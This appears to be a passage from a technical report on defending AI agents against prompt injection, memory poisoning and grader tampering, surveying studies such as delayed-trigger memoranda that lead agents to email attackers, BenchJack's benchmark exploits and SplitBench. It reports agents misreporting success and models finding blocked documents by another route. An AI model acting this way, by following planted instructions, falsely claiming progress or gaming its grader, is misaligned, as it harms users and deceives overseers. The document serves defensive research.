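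ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that lowers a program's trust label when the program reads untrusted material. The developer can run a sub-agent in its own compartment, where its label can fall without affecting the parent's. The result returns to the parent sealed, like a hidden variable. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent can keep using any tool that its lowered label permits. In the accounts job, it could read the log, then the vendor's manual, then the forum, using what it found at each step to choose the next, but the rules would stop it from editing the live configuration. Its finding would still need a check before the parent could use it for that edit.

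With its policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, compared with CaMeL's 4 to 6. This difference could partly be luck with only 21 tasks, but it also appeared in the 105 combinations of tasks and attacks, where ELBA completed 40 to 52 and CaMeL 22 to 30. The extra model calls made ELBA take about three times as long.

The models resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even without the policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a complete takeover. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an injection, they deleted its real task and left it with only that text. Over 735 runs per model, 114 to 310 attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. This test is better evidence for the policies than the ordinary benchmark because it does not depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558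 to 294–351.

The same approach can guarantee where a fact came from. In one test, the compiler let an agent write a bibliography entry only if the entry came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of the agent's 925 citations had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. An error in DBLP would still get through. For the accounts job, a similar rule could ensure that a timing comes from the job's own measurements instead of the forum, but it could not ensure that the timing explains the failure.

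### Short hints and fixed forms

Hu, Jacob and colleagues keep the planner's channel open throughout the job and limit its size. Their Twin Agent has one agent that reads and another that acts. At each step, the reader sees what the acting agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Because the two share most of their context, the reader does not need to summarise everything it has read. For software repairs, the hint is limited to 100 characters. A detector screens it, and the acting agent's instructions warn that it is untrusted.

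The researchers tested Twin Agent with GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs from open-source projects. The acting agent could read the code but not the bug report, where the researchers had planted attacks. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as an undefended agent's 61.2%. An acting agent that received nothing from the reading agent fixed none. This result exaggerates the weakness of strict separation, because the agent had to guess what the bug was, and even a few predefined answers would have helped it.

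The planted attacks succeeded in 97.0% of cases against the undefended agent and in none against Twin Agent. The researchers then tailored attacks to the design, making the reader copy out a hint prepared in advance. These hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 runs, and in 11 runs (4.7%) the acting agent carried out the harmful action. It did not repeat the action when the researchers reran each of those 11 runs five times, so success seems to depend on chance, and an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many chances. One hundred characters is enough for a short command, and Hu, Jacob and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

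For bug fixing, Jacob and colleagues run the whole investigation in quarantine. The quarantined agent has a shell that can change only its own copy of the code, so it can follow one finding to the next and try out repairs without affecting the real project. It then fills in a form with the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that has seen only the form and a clean copy of the code writes three plans. A quarantined judge, which may read the bug report, compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. No free text leaves quarantine, and no injection succeeded in their tests.

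This suits the accounts job better than a program written in advance. The quarantined agent could try and discard theories about connections and file formats on the test copy, then report only the name of a setting and a number within a permitted range. But the company must still decide beforehand what kinds of finding the form can record. If the cause were an expired security certificate and the form had fields only for settings and numbers, the agent could find the cause but not report it.

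## Separate memories for investigation and operation

The quarantined agent's form controls what leaves one investigation, but agents that work on the same systems every day also save notes for later sessions. In Vaid's handover experiment, a fresh context removed most of the influence of bad examples, but saved notes remain after a conversation is cleared. An attacker can exploit these notes without talking to the agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that works through a web page the agent visits in normal use. It also describes an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time when planted items made up less than 0.1% of the memory store.

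Honest mistakes last just as long. Suppose the agent in the accounts job runs out of time while it still believes that the bank has changed its file format, and saves this as a fact in a memory that all the company's agents share. If the agents run 40 sessions a day and the mistake is discovered after seven days, the agents will have read it in 40 × 7 = 280 sessions. A check that keeps 80% of such notes out of the shared memory cuts the expected number to 280 × 0.2 = 56.

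This calculation assumes that every session loads the note, that the check does not change how long discovery takes, and that no session copies the note into a new note. Copying would raise both figures. The 56 is an average over many notes. No session reads a note that the check stops, and 280 sessions read a note that it misses.

### Two memories and the rules between them

A memory plane is a store of agent memory with its own rules on who may read or write to it. The company could keep one plane for research and another for work, and move an item from the first to the second only after a check. Moving an item this way is called promotion.

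The planes can be namespaces, which are named sections of one store, much like folders. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, part of the published guidance of Amazon's cloud business, recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant (a customer organisation), agent or group. Sharing between namespaces should be an exception that someone grants on purpose. In AWS's design, an access policy outside the agent lists the namespaces it may open, so the system refuses a request even if the agent makes up the name of a forbidden one. For the accounts job, the rights could look like this:

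| | Research memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that investigates | Read and write | Read |
| Agent that changes live systems | None | Read |
| Promotion check | Read | Write |

The limit on reading matters because, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, retrieval ranks memories by their similarity to the query without checking whether they should be trusted.

Each item also needs a record of its origin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend storing what an item came from, whether it is still valid, how far to trust it and which later decisions used it. Code can record the channel through which an item arrived and everything the agent had read in that session by then, but it usually can't determine which of those sources shaped the item.

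The next step is to check each note before promoting it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* describes three layers of checks, first on an item's format, then on its content for injections and forbidden topics, and then on whether it fits the current task. Doubtful items go into a queue for a person to review. AWS warns that many developers check only what comes from users, although material also enters memory from tools, other agents and summaries of older entries. Microsoft advises confirming that the user wants the memory saved, and avoiding automatic saving from untrusted sources. Applying this advice to every note would stop the agent from keeping most of its research. A separate research memory lets the agent keep those notes without letting them determine what it does to live systems.

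*When Evidence Changes* (2026) mentions two stricter designs. MemTxn accepts an update only if its value appears in the evidence the agent cites, which would catch an invented number but not a log line the agent misread. MemTX holds back irreversible tool calls while the agent relies on beliefs the system has not yet accepted.

Expiry limits the damage from false notes that get through. If notes expired after two days, the wrong diagnosis would reach at most 80 sessions, or 16 on average with the 80% check in place. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a more gradual version, in which an entry's trust score falls with age until the agent no longer uses it as an example. True notes expire too, and agents then have to rediscover the information. A session that saves a false note again in its own words would also restart the expiry period, unless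 the new note inherited the old one's expiry date.

The last part is a versioned history that allows rollback to an earlier state. AWS's memory service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so investigators can see what information an agent had at the time. To catch poisoning, AWS also recommends signing each sensitive record when an agent saves it and checking the signature when an agent reads it. This check detects only changes made after the record was saved, so it would not catch the note about the bank's file format, which was already false when the agent saved it.

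Software can enforce a good deal of this design, but each part also depends on somebody's judgment:

| Part | What code can enforce | What a model or person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces and rights | Which agent can open which memory | Which agents need which facts |
| Record of origin | The channel and the earlier items | Whether the source was right |
| Promotion | Format, permitted values, a required approval | Whether the claim is true and safe to reuse |
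| Expiry | The date on which an item lapses | How long a finding stays true |
| History and rollback | Old versions and signatures | Which entry was bad |

The content of the notes depends even more on the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes direct writes, in which an explicit command sets the text, from inferred writes, in which the model decides what to save. Inferred writes happen when the agent follows a standing instruction to remember useful things, summarises a full context window or turns experience into a procedure. Code can send all of these writes to the research memory, but it can't ensure they are accurate.

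### Toxic material that survives summarising

A summary can hide the content that a filter is meant to detect. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated forum discussions among agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent saw a running summary and the message it was replying to. They ran each of 200 discussions twice, and the first agent that replied was instructed to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. Everything else stayed the same, so a difference in the other agents' messages must come from that first agent. The classifier Detoxify scored every text from 0 to 1 and flagged anything that reached 0.5.

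It flagged none of the summaries, which scored an average of 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the constructive ones. The messages that agents wrote after reading the summaries averaged 0.141 and 0.001. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, since at least 99% of the summaries scored below 0.03.

Cleaning the finished summary still left a gap of 0.086 with one method and 0.103 with another. Cleaning each message before summarising it reduced the gap to between 0.0004 and 0.0006. Part of this advantage may not come from the summary, because cleaning a message first also cleaned the copy that the next agent read directly. But the summary does have some influence by itself, since the gap was 0.097 when agents saw only the summary.

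The effect varies a lot in size. With Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.015 before any defence, with a standard error of 0.008, which is hard to tell from zero. Both models are old, and hostility is not the same as a false belief. A summary of the accounts job could similarly drop "the agent suspected" and present the format change as fact, but Wang, Goyal and colleagues did not test this. Their results support the order in AWS's guidance, which puts content checks before summarising entries for long-term memory.

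### An instruction that waits for a later session

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks in which an agent reads planted text in one session and acts on it in a later one. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here come from its October revision. Each run had four sessions, and the system erased the conversation between them. In the first, a user asked the agent to look up the organisation's compliance rules and save them. The document collection contained a planted memorandum that required outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. The second and third sessions were unrelated. In the fourth, a user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker.

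Leong tested 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them ten times. Seven emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another 11 did so in some runs. A programming error in the earlier version had discarded the saved instruction. GPT-5.1 leaked in all ten runs without the error and in none of ten with the error restored, which is good evidence that the influence passed through memory.

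Three models saved the address in most runs but never leaked anything in 40 runs each. However, they had sent almost no email, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. A memory can therefore look harmless until the task changes. The last two models leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where the saved note was a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 where it was a warning, asked for verification or was missing. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that saving a source's instruction along with doubts about it is safer than saving the instruction alone.

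Leong also compared six defences on nine open models, chosen because the attack had worked on them in earlier tests. Filters on the user's message did not cover the planted document. Filters on retrieved documents did, but the small models they used removed nothing. Removing the tool that recalls saved notes stopped the attack in eight of the nine models. But in a further test, three other models got around this by finding the original document again, and leaked in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.1 did the same until Leong also removed its document search. The company in the accounts job would therefore have to keep both the forum thread and notes about it away from the agent that edits live systems.

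Another test shows why code should enforce the rules on memory. Leong marked the recalled note as unvalidated and left the model to decide what to do with it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both leaked in all 50 runs. An outright ban on following instructions from memory stopped every leak from GPT-5.1 but none from GPT-4.1-mini.

All the tools in the study were simulated, so the rates do not predict what would happen in a real company. None of the six defences inspected the note as the agent saved it, so the study does not show how well a promotion check would have worked.

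### Workspaces in a mathematics team

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from July 2026 that separates files in a similar way. A coordinator divides a mathematical problem into subtasks and gives each sub-agent its own folder. The sub-agent can read the earlier results it needs but write only in that folder. File permissions enforce this, so a later agent cannot alter or delete its predecessor's work. A result reaches other agents only after it passes validation and the coordinator approves it.

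The coordinator passes files on without reading their contents. This matters because, in Xie and colleagues' tests, false claims spread much further from a coordinator than from a worker. Only the coordinator can change the ledger that records each task's progress, so a sub-agent cannot mark its own work as finished.

The validation is unusually strong when the team writes its proofs in Lean. One agent tries out proofs in scratch files, the Lean compiler checks them, and only a different agent may merge them into the main project. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question that the mathematicians asked, so a reviewing agent has to judge that. In one case the reviewer found that the formal version assumed too much of a computer calculation without proof, and sent it back.

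In long-term memory, the team stores proven results, partial proofs and "obstructions" (approaches that failed) as separate kinds of record. Before the team stores material from an outside source, an agent has to summarise the main points and wait for a person to confirm them. In the accounts job, an obstruction could record that the bank's file format has not changed, along with the test that showed this.

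The team solved 11 mathematical problems in two months, one of them with 137 sub-agents, so strict workspaces are compatible with long and difficult work. But the evidence is a set of case studies, which do not show how many errors the workspaces prevented. The researchers left several of the 11 proofs unformalised, and few companies have any check as strong as Lean.

AWS's guidance divides memory mainly by who owns it, while Cao and colleagues divide files by how far a result has progressed. A company that followed only AWS's divisions could keep each customer's data separate but still let one agent's guess reach every other agent in the same group. It could prevent this by using AWS's tools to create separate namespaces for research and work. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* ranks practice on five levels, and organisations don't apply the same checks to every route into memory until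 the fourth. AWS gives no test results for its recommendations.

### Judging a note before anyone has used it

The promotion check is the hardest part of this design to get right, because an item's harm may appear only in a later setting. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work, using 1,227 test cases and ten models. Some cases included a single planted note that was openly harmful. Others included several planted notes that were harmful only in combination, or one that had no effect until a particular task came up, such as preparing a monthly report. The table gives the share of cases in which the model later behaved as the attacker intended.

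| Defence | One openly harmful note | Notes harmful only together | Note that waits for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Three filters combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The combined defence checked notes before saving them, filtered out unusual ones and gave less weight to unreliable sources when retrieving notes. It lowered accuracy on tasks without an attack by less than one percentage point. Notes from tools or other agents did more harm than notes from users, which supports stricter checks on research material.

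Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before saving are inherently prone to missing delayed harm. The consistency check's results fit this conclusion, since it cut the success of openly harmful notes by 89% and that of waiting notes by only 64%. But the judge was about equally effective against both, with cuts of 73% and 75%, perhaps because a waiting note often states its condition openly and a careful reader can foresee the harm. Notes that are harmful only together are harder for the judge to catch because it reads them one at a time, and it cut their success by 57%.

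The combined filters reduced attacks by 78% to 91%, so the 80% in the accounts example is close to what the best of these defences achieved. With a waiting note and only the consistency check, the expected number of affected sessions would be about 101 instead of 56. The benchmark and the example are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark measures changed behaviour and the example counts sessions that read the note.

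A stronger judge may do better. Leong showed the planted memorandum to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times each, and they flagged it every time without flagging any of the ordinary documents. Judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had never flagged it. But every trial used the same memorandum, so the result is only weak evidence about other attacks.

These rates concern deliberate attacks, but the note about the bank's file format contains no instruction and sounds reasonable. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends comparing such claims with a reference text and asking a second model, because models often sound confident about things they have made up. A second model that reads the same log might misread the same line. Comparing one of the bank's new files with an old one would be a better check.

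A promotion rule can also work without judging an item's content. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses the channel an item came through to fix, at the time the agent saves it, what the item may influence. As with trust labels, anything the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted. This closes a gap in defences that inspect text, which can miss a hostile web page once the agent has paraphrased it, because the paraphrase looks like the agent's own note. As a strict form of endorsement, the rule lets an untrusted item drive a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that specific action. Repeated copies of the same web page don't count as confirmation.

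In Louck's tests on eight models, attacks that disguised an item's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one. A model checker examined all 3,270 reachable states of a small version, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct when the agent saves the item, and it does not cover memory that several agents share.

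Under this rule, the wrong diagnosis could not cause an edit to the live system, because the log it came from contains customers' text. The correct finding about the 60-second limit came from the same log, so it would also have to wait for two confirmations or a person. The rule restricts only actions, so an agent investigating the next failure could still read the false note and waste hours on it.

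### Repairing memory after a bad note

Every check misses some false notes, so the company also needs a way to undo them. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what it cost. *ChronoMem* (2026) can return the whole memory to an earlier version. In the accounts example, this would remove the false note along with everything else the agents had learned in 280 sessions. Some cloud services can restore a single entry instead, but this would leave in place any notes that later sessions had based on it.

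In August, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, proposed a repair that falls between these two:

1. The runtime logs which memories, tool results and claims each step uses. Once someone has identified a faulty note, software follows these links forward to find everything that depended on it.
2. The software keeps any affected claim or plan that also rests on independent evidence.
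3. It deletes the faulty note and puts unsupported notes derived from it where agents cannot retrieve them.
4. It reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

On 150 test cases, this method produced a correct new answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model judge directed the repair. It kept every sound memory and made 41.8% fewer model calls than the judge. But when an agent reused the repaired memory, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after repairs directed by the judge.

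This may be partly because the method removes a derived note only if it repeats a number, identifier, date or status word from the faulty one. A note with instructions to run the bank's files through the converter might contain none of these and stay in use. The second step is also lenient, because it keeps a plan if one independent source supports even part of it.

The method also works only if the logs are complete and someone has found the faulty note, which takes seven days in the accounts example. It repairs only the agent's own records. If one of the 280 sessions had installed the converter on the live system, someone would have to find and remove it separately.

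## Read-only verifiers with a fresh context

After a repair to a live system, someone has to check whether it worked. In the accounts job, the agent raises the limit to 300 seconds, restarts the job and reports success, but that report comes from the same context as the repair. A read-only verifier can inspect the work and the state of the systems involved but can't change either, and the agent can't alter the verifier's inputs. Many designs also start the verifier in a fresh context, so that it doesn't see how the agent reached its conclusion.

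### Three properties that designers often run together

| Property | What it prevents in the accounts job | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier cannot change the work | The verifier edits the configuration itself, perhaps because of an instruction in a payment reference | The same text can still lead it to a wrong verdict |
| The agent cannot change the verifier or its evidence | The agent alters the check, or the records behind it, until the repair seems to pass | A well-protected check can test the wrong thing |
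| The verifier does not see the agent's reasoning | The verifier accepts the new limit because the agent's case for it is persuasive | Two models can make the same mistake separately |

A design can have any of these properties without the others. An agent that reviews its own edit with its tools switched off cannot change the work, but all its old reasoning is still in its context. A test script doesn't use that reasoning, but passing the test proves little if the agent can edit the script. A fresh session with write access may fix the problems it finds, leaving those fixes unchecked.

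None of the properties makes a verdict effective, either: other agents still copied cheats that Vaid's AI reviewer had rejected.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews work better without the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

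In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two.

| Reviewer | What it could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Old session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the piece | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
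| Old session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in the fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the old session was not significant (p = 0.26).

The original version of the paper reported a significant lead over all three alternatives, based on the first of the three runs. While revising it, Song found a problem in the third run of the single old-session review. The script that wrote the result files already contained 92% of that run's problem descriptions, word for word, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output and excluded the run. Its F1 was only 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session's lead significant (p = 0.043).

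These results are better evidence against asking a model to review twice than against letting it see how it did the work. The single old-session review could see the whole conversation and did about as well as the fresh session. The weakest reviewer could also see its own first review, which may be why it did worse. Language also complicates the comparison, because the old-session reviews were in Korean and many of the fresh ones were in English. The software that matched reported problems to planted errors compared keywords with Korean text, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

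The software also counted any real but unplanted error as a false alarm, which lowers precision. That does not explain the low recall, since every kind of reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

Larger studies have measured related effects. Khullar and colleagues, for example, found that models are lenient towards their own actions. Tsui (2026), which Song cites, tested 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from outside, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Presenting the work as someone else's may therefore help more with such models than it did in Song's experiment.

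### Adding a different model

In October, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces and added three reviewers from other developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main comparison, all reviewers worked in fresh sessions and saw only the finished pieces. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7%. The 14-point gap was significant, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 22 points.

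If the errors missed by one reviewer were independent of those missed by the other, the expected share found by Claude and GPT-5.4 together would be

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 0.64

The result was 0.57, so each model was more likely than average to miss an error that the other had missed. Some errors are probably hard for any reader to catch, and adding a second model does not fully remove that problem.

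The gap also doesn't establish that using a different model helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so each headline figure is the highest in its range.

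Models from other developers also made mistakes of their own. Based on a rough keyword search, 187 of their 1,995 false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's training, and most of these flagged a tool or feature as non-existent. In the accounts job, a reviewer might reject a correct repair because its training didn't cover the setting.

### Measuring the result directly

All these reviewers judge a text, as the reviewers in Xie and colleagues' frameworks did. They cannot confirm from anything the agent writes that tonight's payments will reach the ledger.

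In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) describe an "out-of-band" evaluator that measures the result itself instead of relying on the agent's transcript. It runs as a separately scheduled process and uses its own tools to read the database, the version history, web analytics and a ledger that nobody can overwrite. If the figures have not changed and the agent has no valid evidence of progress, such as a recorded code change, the evaluator leaves a rejection file that the agent must read before starting its next cycle.

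In July 2026, researchers tested the idea with an agent that edited a signup page to attract more users. A simulator calculated the number of signups from page properties such as size, the number of steps and whether there was a clear button. The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that they could fetch a secret string from the simulator's server and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. They searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

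The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. They tested each in three runs of six cycles, and the page started at 33.3 signups.

| Basis for the decision | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

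The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle of the experiment, although more than half of its changes did not increase signups. The simulator had perfect rates because it accepted a change only if signups rose, so the stronger model's errors are more informative. That model saw the complete files, every edit and its own past verdicts, and was instructed to reject a change unless the evidence supported it. It still accepted a plausible endorsement above the signup button that reduced signups by ten, and it rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16.

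The model's problem was missing information. Another task had five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with an email field. On that task, the same model accepted no unhelpful changes, while decisions based on the agent's own report were still wrong half the time. So a model that reads the work can be enough to verify it when the work contains the evidence.

Other studies that Park and Choi discuss suggest that this depends on the task. Gabor and colleagues (2025) found that a model judge detected cheating on coding tasks very well and that hidden tests added little. Advani (2026) tested five judges with five prompts and found that no combination reliably detected when agents had failed but confidently declared success.

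The evaluator may not need to show the agent its measurements. When it reported only whether it had accepted a change, the page ended at 110.0 signups, close to the 113.0 reached when the agent saw the full figures. There were too few runs to rule out a real difference, but withholding the figures would give an agent less information to optimize against.

A direct measurement can also be too narrow. When the agent removed email verification, signups rose and the evaluator accepted the change. The model that read the files rejected such a change because it would add unverified signups, which was arguably the better decision. In the accounts job, an evaluator that checked only whether the job finished would accept a setting that made the job skip every payment it could not read.

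### Checking what should have stayed the same

A verifier can catch such side effects if it also has a list of what must not change. TaskVM, which Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) present in *Task-State Governance*, works this way. It is a system for agents that operate applications through their screens, and it dates from October 2026. The user specifies the values that the agent should establish and the values that it must preserve. A task is complete only if

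S_observed ⊨ S_desired and S_observed ⊨ S_preserve

where S_observed is what fresh screenshots show and ⊨ means "satisfies". If a user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but the flight booking must not. The verifier also looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent gets no credit for a value that was already correct. It has no access to the conversation of the model that carries out the task, and that model's report of success cannot close the task.

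Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks. A separate program with access to the applications' internal state scored the results.

| System | Tasks that passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 87.0% | 19,960 s |
| Direct agent | 18 of 36 | 76.1% | 9,010 s |
| Agent that plans first | 17 of 36 | 73.7% | 6,695 s |

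The direct agent often declared success before a web application had saved its changes, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring fields when it changed its plan. TaskVM's verifier should catch both kinds of failure. However, TaskVM's lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could easily be luck. TaskVM also represents and carries out tasks differently from the other agents, so any real advantage may not come entirely from the verifier. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

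TaskVM used GPT-5.6-sol for every role, so the verifier could misread a screen in the same way as the model that did the work. The verifier can also protect only values that someone has listed and that appear on a screen.

### Keeping the agent out of the grader

These designs work only if the agent cannot tamper with the check. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports that designers of coding benchmarks have often failed to ensure this. Its auditing agent, BenchJack, looks for ways to score well without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most common causes were graders that ran in an environment the agent could alter and graders that trusted output the agent could influence.

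Repairs worked poorly where the agent and the grader shared an environment. Patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better isolation and stricter handling of the agent's output. Up to three rounds of patching brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four and to zero on two. Because BenchJack was deliberately looking for exploits, the audit shows what an agent could do but doesn't measure how often agents do it.

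Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, rebuilt the grading of two benchmarks so that the agent's code never runs where the answers are. Their framework, SplitBench, dates from November 2026 and works in four steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies only the files it changed within permitted directories.
2. SplitBench adds these files to a clean copy of the original system and runs each test in a fresh environment without network access.
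3. The test environment returns the values that the agent's code produced, without deciding whether they are correct.
4. A grader outside that environment compares the values with the expected answers.

In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The test environment receives the expression and returns a result, while the grader keeps the expected answer, "ace". If the agent's code takes over the test environment, it can report that every test passed, but the grader checks only the returned result.

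The researchers had AI agents convert 180 of the benchmarks' 202 tasks to this scheme. On the same files, SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The agents also wrote 429 trial attacks on the grading, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. However, the researchers admitted a converted task only if it had rejected its attacks.

A later test is stronger evidence because it had no such condition. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked every task with full knowledge of the grading code but not of the answers, and SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts. None of the other 42 exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 33 of them, the original task's tests were so loose that they accepted work that did not solve the task, a problem that protecting the verifier does not fix.

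In the conversion work, a separate agent reviewed each of the 180 conversions and reported problems in 173 before approving them. In 67 tasks, at least one was a security problem. The reviewer still approved two faulty conversions, including one with the expected answer in a comment in the grader's code. The attack campaign exposed both, which supports using trial attacks as well as review.

Smaller teams can use many of the same protections. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed a reliable pass-or-fail check for *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, their study of how much energy compressed models use. They kept the expected answers outside the agent's workspace. Where an agent could have memorised the answer for a visible input, the verifier generated new inputs from private random seeds. Submitted functions ran in separate processes that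 could not create files, start other programs or open network connections, and the agent's database tools blocked all writes.

Before using a verifier, Abkin and colleagues tried to read its hidden files, escape its restrictions, forge success messages and submit fixed answers. The verifier had to resist these attacks and accept correct reference solutions. Without the second requirement, a verifier that rejected everything would pass every trial attack.

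### How much the verifier should know

If the agent had cleared the fault by editing the ledger, a verifier that had not seen the company's order to leave the ledger alone might have accepted the edit as a successful repair. A verifier that had read the whole session would have seen the order, but also the agent's argument that the time limit was the entire problem, so it might not have looked for other causes.

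Song's results slightly favour withholding the original request from the reviewer. In the March experiment, a fresh reviewer had an F1 of 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.057). In the October experiment, withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these October differences for significance, and the pattern changes if failed sessions count as zero.

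However, these experiments give little reason to hide the company's order from the verifier. The planted errors were wrong facts, contradictions, unsuitable assumptions about the setting, misleading passages and omissions, and a careful reader can find most of these from the piece alone. The experiments did not include sound work that broke an explicit instruction, which is when a verifier most needs the order.

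The reviewing agent for SplitBench had an intermediate amount of information: the original task, the instructions for converting it and the finished conversion. It found problems in nearly all the conversions, but nobody tested whether it would have done better with more or less information.

The agent's transcript can still be useful to a different checker. Three of the attacks that passed SplitBench returned the right values by illegitimate means, and a grader that sees only values cannot detect this. Houlamy and colleagues suggest having people or automated monitors read the transcripts separately. They advise against letting a monitor change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes its own transcript and could mislead the monitor. To follow this advice, a company could have one checker judge the result without the transcript, and another checker search the transcript for rule-breaking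 and report to a person.

For the accounts job, the verifier could have this reading list:

| The verifier may read | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The order and permissions, in the company's own words | What the agent had to achieve and what it could change |
| The configuration before and after the repair, with its version history | Whether the agent changed anything except the time limit |
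| The scheduler's record of start times, end times and errors | Whether the job has run to completion since the restart |
| The number and total value of each day's payments, directly from the bank | What should have reached the ledger |
| The ledger, through a read-only account, and a copy from before the repair | Whether the payments arrived and the older entries are unchanged |

The list leaves out the agent's messages and notes, the forum thread and the text of payment references, so the verifier has no access to the agent's argument and little exposure to text that outsiders can write. It can return only "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell", with the number of any condition that failed. The agent must not have write access to the verifier's script or to any record on the list, except the configuration it has to edit. Before relying on the verifier, the company could try it on the test copy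 with one correct repair and several bad ones, such as an edited ledger, a forged completion record and a setting that skips unreadable payments.

The company's condition should be that older ledger entries stay the same and that every new entry comes from the job. A rule that the ledger must not change would fail every successful repair, because the job posts payments there.

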